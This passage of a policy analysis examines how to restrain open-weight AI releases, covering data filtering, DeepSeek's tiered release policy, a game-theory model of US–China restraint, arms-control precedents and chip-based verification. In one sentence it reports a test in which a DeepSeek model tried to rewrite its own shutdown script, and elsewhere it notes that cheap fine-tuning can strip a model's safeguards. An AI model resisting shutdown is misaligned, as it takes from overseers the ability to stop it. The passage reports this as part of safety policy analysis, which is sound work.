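Filtering looks affordable. O'Brien and colleagues needed 80 Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, which costs about $8,600 at $3 per chip per hour. If the cost grew in line with the amount of text, filtering the 14.8 trillion tokens behind DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $230,000. A filtering mistake would cost more, because a developer may discover only at the end of training that its filter removed too little or too much, and then have to train the model again. Filtering also makes models less useful to some honest users, since a model that knows little about dangerous viruses is less help to someone developing a vaccine.

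Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models from 2025. Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI mentioned selecting training data for safety, though some of these passages concerned later stages of training. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported fine-tuning its model to test the worst case. DeepSeek and Z.ai mentioned none of these methods in their documentation for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. Developers may do more than they report, but the tests of later Chinese models suggest that any safeguards added to those models were weak.

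These methods protect the public only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model uses them. If OpenAI removes information about biological weapons from its training data and another developer doesn't, a criminal can download the other model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that filtering requires access to the training process, so an outsider can't do it afterwards. A government could make filtering compulsory, perhaps as part of a legal duty to reduce risks, but the rule would again depend on penalties, which are difficult to enforce against foreign labs.

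DeepSeek made the most significant voluntary change on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy for deciding which weights to release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model online will no longer imply approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek will test models without the filters that protect its online service. A week earlier, the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI had reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without such filters and 12% with them. However, the reported policy doesn't explicitly require hostile fine-tuning, which is a stronger test than removing the filters.

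DeepSeek will sort models into three tiers for each of four dangers: hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and loss of control. If a model matches the leading closed models in any of these, DeepSeek can publish it only after finding a documented margin of safety. A model below that level that matches or beats the best open model needs safeguards, testing and approval from an ethics committee. A model weaker than the best open model can be released under standard procedures. DeepSeek's own experts make these judgements, and the company hasn't promised to publish its full analysis. The limit for the lowest tier rises when competitors publish stronger open models. Now that Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek could release a model almost as good at hacking without the extra checks, provided it was also behind the best open models on the other three dangers.

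## Comparative evidence on international agreements

An American court can't make the Chinese government pay a fine, but Beijing can order a Chinese lab not to publish a model. An international agreement would use that power by having each government restrain its own companies. Each would have a reason to keep doing so because it wanted the other side's companies restrained too. If one government broke the agreement, the other could respond by letting its own labs publish, without needing to collect a penalty. Inspections would help each side check whether the other was complying.

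### When both states hold back

Suppose two states each have a lab that could publish a model with dangerous hacking abilities. Suppose also that publishing gains the lab's own state 4 points in customers and influence, while each published model does 3 points of harm to each state, because criminals anywhere can download it and attack either of them. A state that publishes alone gets 4 − 3 = 1, and the other gets −3. If both publish, each gets 4 − 6 = −2.

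| State A | State B | Payoffs to A and B without inspections | Payoffs with a 60% chance of early detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Publishes | Holds back | 1, −3 | −0.8, −2.4 |
| Holds back | Publishes | −3, 1 | −2.4, −0.8 |
| Publishes | Publishes | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without inspections, each state does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both therefore publish and end up worse off than if neither had (a prisoner's dilemma).

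The last column assumes that inspectors have a 60% chance of noticing a planned release early enough for the other state to publish its own model at the same time. State A's expected payoff from cheating is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−2) = −0.8, so it does better by holding back if it expects B to hold back. With these payoffs, any chance of detection above one in three is enough. But if A expects B to publish, A still prefers to publish too, so inspections make mutual restraint possible but don't guarantee it.

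The result also depends on how much each state values publishing. If publishing were worth less than 3, each state would hold back even without an agreement. If it were worth more than 6, both would rather publish than have neither publish, and inspections couldn't change that. China may value publishing highly, since *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI.

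States also face this choice with each new generation of models. A state that cheats gains 1 once, but loses 2 in every later round if the other side starts publishing too. Since anyone can see that a model is public, the prospect of those losses might deter both states from cheating even without inspectors. It works less well if a state can blame the release on a thief, or thinks a single release would give it a lasting advantage.

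An agreement between the United States and China could gain much more time than any threat that deterred only American labs, though other countries would still limit what the two could achieve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they thought the next country would probably need a couple of years.

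### The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that only North Korea left the treaty in its first 50 years, and that no country had produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without ever joining.

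This record doesn't prove that the treaty works, because states that don't want a bomb are the most likely to sign. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join treaties, and found that members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. They gave two explanations. One is that the treaty gives states information about each other's behaviour, which makes the consequences of cheating worse. The other is domestic politics. For example, a leader who breaks an international promise may face opposition at home.

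Other statistical work is less conclusive. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites 13 quantitative studies with mixed results and discusses whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect. Nearly every country has joined, leaving few non-members for comparison, and few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons. American pressure on dependent allies, which Miller studied, could also explain some of the restraint.

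Iraq secretly worked on a nuclear bomb while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared, and they missed most of the work until after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider access. An AI agreement that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

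### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the OPCW, and 193 members. By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Scher and colleagues count 97 declared production facilities.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention broke it. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions over earlier attacks, and the strongest measure the members took themselves was to suspend Syria's voting rights in 2021. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English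 city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member is known to have done so. Governments may fear that their accusation will prove false, or that the other state will demand an inspection in return. A right to inspect AI facilities might go unused for the same reasons.

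The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectorate, only a support office with a handful of staff. The Soviet Union helped to draft it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit the leak until 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets.

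The contrast suggests that inspections help, but biological weapons are also harder to inspect. They need no large stockpiles, and the equipment used to make them can also make vaccines. *Our WMD treaties are working*, a review of five agreements on weapons of mass destruction, concludes that the agreements have, to varying degrees, curbed the spread and use of these weapons.

### Which parts of AI can inspectors see?

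Training a leading model resembles making nuclear material, because it requires large, expensive sites. Intelligence agencies can find big data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply. A few companies also make nearly all the advanced chips. Fine-tuning is more like biological research, because a few chips in an ordinary office are enough to remove a model's safeguards without anyone outside noticing.

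A breach of an AI agreement is harder to repair than a breach of any of these treaties because model weights can be copied. Inspectors can destroy a stockpile of sarin, and North Korea's development of nuclear weapons did not give them to every other country. If one state allowed a dangerous model's weights to become public, every state and criminal group could have them the same day. An agreement would therefore have to prevent releases, and the best place to check compliance is the training run.

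Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how such checks could work. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs, including the data it used. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that each fingerprint matched a point in a run the developer had declared, repeating parts of the calculation if necessary.

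Inspectors wouldn't need to check many chips. If 1% of a state's registered chips had been used for forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, whether the state owned 100,000 chips or a million. Sampling covers only the chips inspectors know about, so smuggled chips would leave a serious gap.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining several methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for employees who report violations. Most of the hardware still has to be built and tested against attempts to fool it.

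### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have written the most detailed proposal. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and want to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades, until researchers can make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council, each with a veto.

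Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every member would have to move all clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The draft sets these limits on training:

| Operations used | Rule | Minimum time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
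| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | About a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and only listed methods are allowed | Up to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medicine | More than two years |
| More than 10²³, in further training of an existing model | Banned | More than ten weeks |

DeepSeek-V3 used about three times the 10²⁴ limit. The agreement would therefore prevent the training of new open-weight flagship models, so it would not need a separate rule on publication.

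Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models, open and closed, trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The draft agreement would instead prevent large modifications to public weights. But the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed only about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations by the usual rule of thumb, roughly 800 times less than the monitoring threshold. So people could still strip a model's safeguards without breaking the agreement.

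The memory limit would have more effect on the largest open models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, and Kimi K3's files take up 1,560. Anyone wanting to hold the whole model in fast memory would need a cluster large enough to require monitoring, unless they first compressed the files. Smaller models would stay outside the monitoring system.

Other proposals would use bans aimed at specific dangers instead of limits on training. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on unacceptable AI risks by the end of 2026. Its short text doesn't mention open weights. A ban on releasing models with certain abilities would cover open-weight releases more directly than a training limit, but governments would have to agree on how to test for those abilities.

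### Objections to an agreement

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Arms control is also in poor shape. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump declined a Russian offer to keep observing New START's main limits for a year. Schwab and colleagues cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful coordination on AI will become possible only after a cross-border crisis.

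Supporters can answer that hostile states have accepted intrusive limits before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency measures and adding stricter rules as political support grows. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, complicates an agreement because Beijing claims it as part of China. But Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and could accept chip inspections in the same way.

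Technical progress may be harder to deal with. The computing power needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold a year, so a training limit would have to become 27 times stricter after three years to have the same effect. Eventually the limit would have to cover home computers. The draft would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable, with compliance checked through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. But the Soviet Union hid a programme of similar size for years, so the research ban is probably the least reliable part of the plan.

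An agreement like this could also help governments abuse their power, because they would keep registers of computers, watch researchers and decide who could train a model. Scher and colleagues reply that the risk is greater without an agreement, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. For a more limited agreement on open-weight releases, governments could use less intrusive checks, such as testing a finished model before publication.

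Poorer countries might object that two rich or powerful states would set the rules for everyone. The draft would deny advanced AI chips to countries that stayed out, and the coalition could put economic sanctions on them. Poorer countries would also lose the benefits of new open models. They have little influence on existing agreements. Schwab and colleagues point out that none of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention was African.

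Scher and colleagues would let other countries join the council later and offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The NPT similarly offered its members peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every country joined. But many members complain that the nuclear powers have kept their weapons and restricted the technology. An AI agreement would therefore need firmer promises, such as a guaranteed share of computing time.

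### The US–China talks

Talks between the US and China have advanced quickly in 2026 but remain far less ambitious than the MIRI draft. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) says the two governments agreed in May to start a new round on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could show Washington how advanced China's AI was and where it was vulnerable. That would be useful even without a treaty, and it resembles the information exchange that Fuhrmann and Lupu credit for some of the NPT's effect.

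When Xi visited the White House in September, the United States and China agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

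Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This extends a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions only a general call by Xi for cooperation on AI security and human control.

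None of these commitments appears to cover open-weight releases. The closest is a plan to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually support a rule on which weights a lab may publish. The incident channel could also carry warnings about attacks that used an open model, but people would already have the weights by then.

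A wider agreement would face American resistance. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) sees the talks as part of a changing rivalry in which both governments are tightening control over frontier AI. Controls that each government adopts for its own reasons, such as the limits on weights that Beijing has discussed, could still make an agreement easier because it would require fewer changes.

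### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but doesn't recommend particular policies. Neither body covers military AI or can restrict a release. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026.

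China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. An action plan that China published at the same time favours sharing open-source technology. An organisation that followed this plan could give poorer countries more influence and better access to AI, but countries would be unlikely to use it to negotiate limits on open weights.

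### Do sanctions threats damage cooperation?

Bessent threatened Chinese labs with sanctions in July 2026 and proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials two months later. The talks were possible partly because the two governments kept the subjects separate. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks did not cover chip controls. The Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which still went ahead. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) nevertheless expected the new chip restrictions to test a fragile improvement in relations.

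In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over an unrelated dispute, American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI talks may have survived because they require little of either side. If China came to rely on the talks for something valuable, it would lose more by walking out, but Washington would also lose more by provoking it.

Sanctions can also hinder technical work. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, some American companies held back from international standards groups because they weren't sure what they could legally share with Huawei's engineers. The Commerce Department had to issue an exemption in 2020. Western researchers might hesitate for the same reason to test an unreleased model with a blacklisted Chinese lab or to warn the lab privately about a fault. Washington would give up little by clearly exempting safety work.

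A threat may also discourage a lab from cooperating if cooperation doesn't protect it. Z.ai signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before the United States put it on the Entity List. The listing was unrelated to the commitments, but other Chinese labs could reasonably conclude that signing doesn't protect them from American pressure.

Threats can help start negotiations, as they probably did before the 2015 agreement on commercial hacking. But the US government has not offered to drop any threat in return for restraint in releasing open-weight models.
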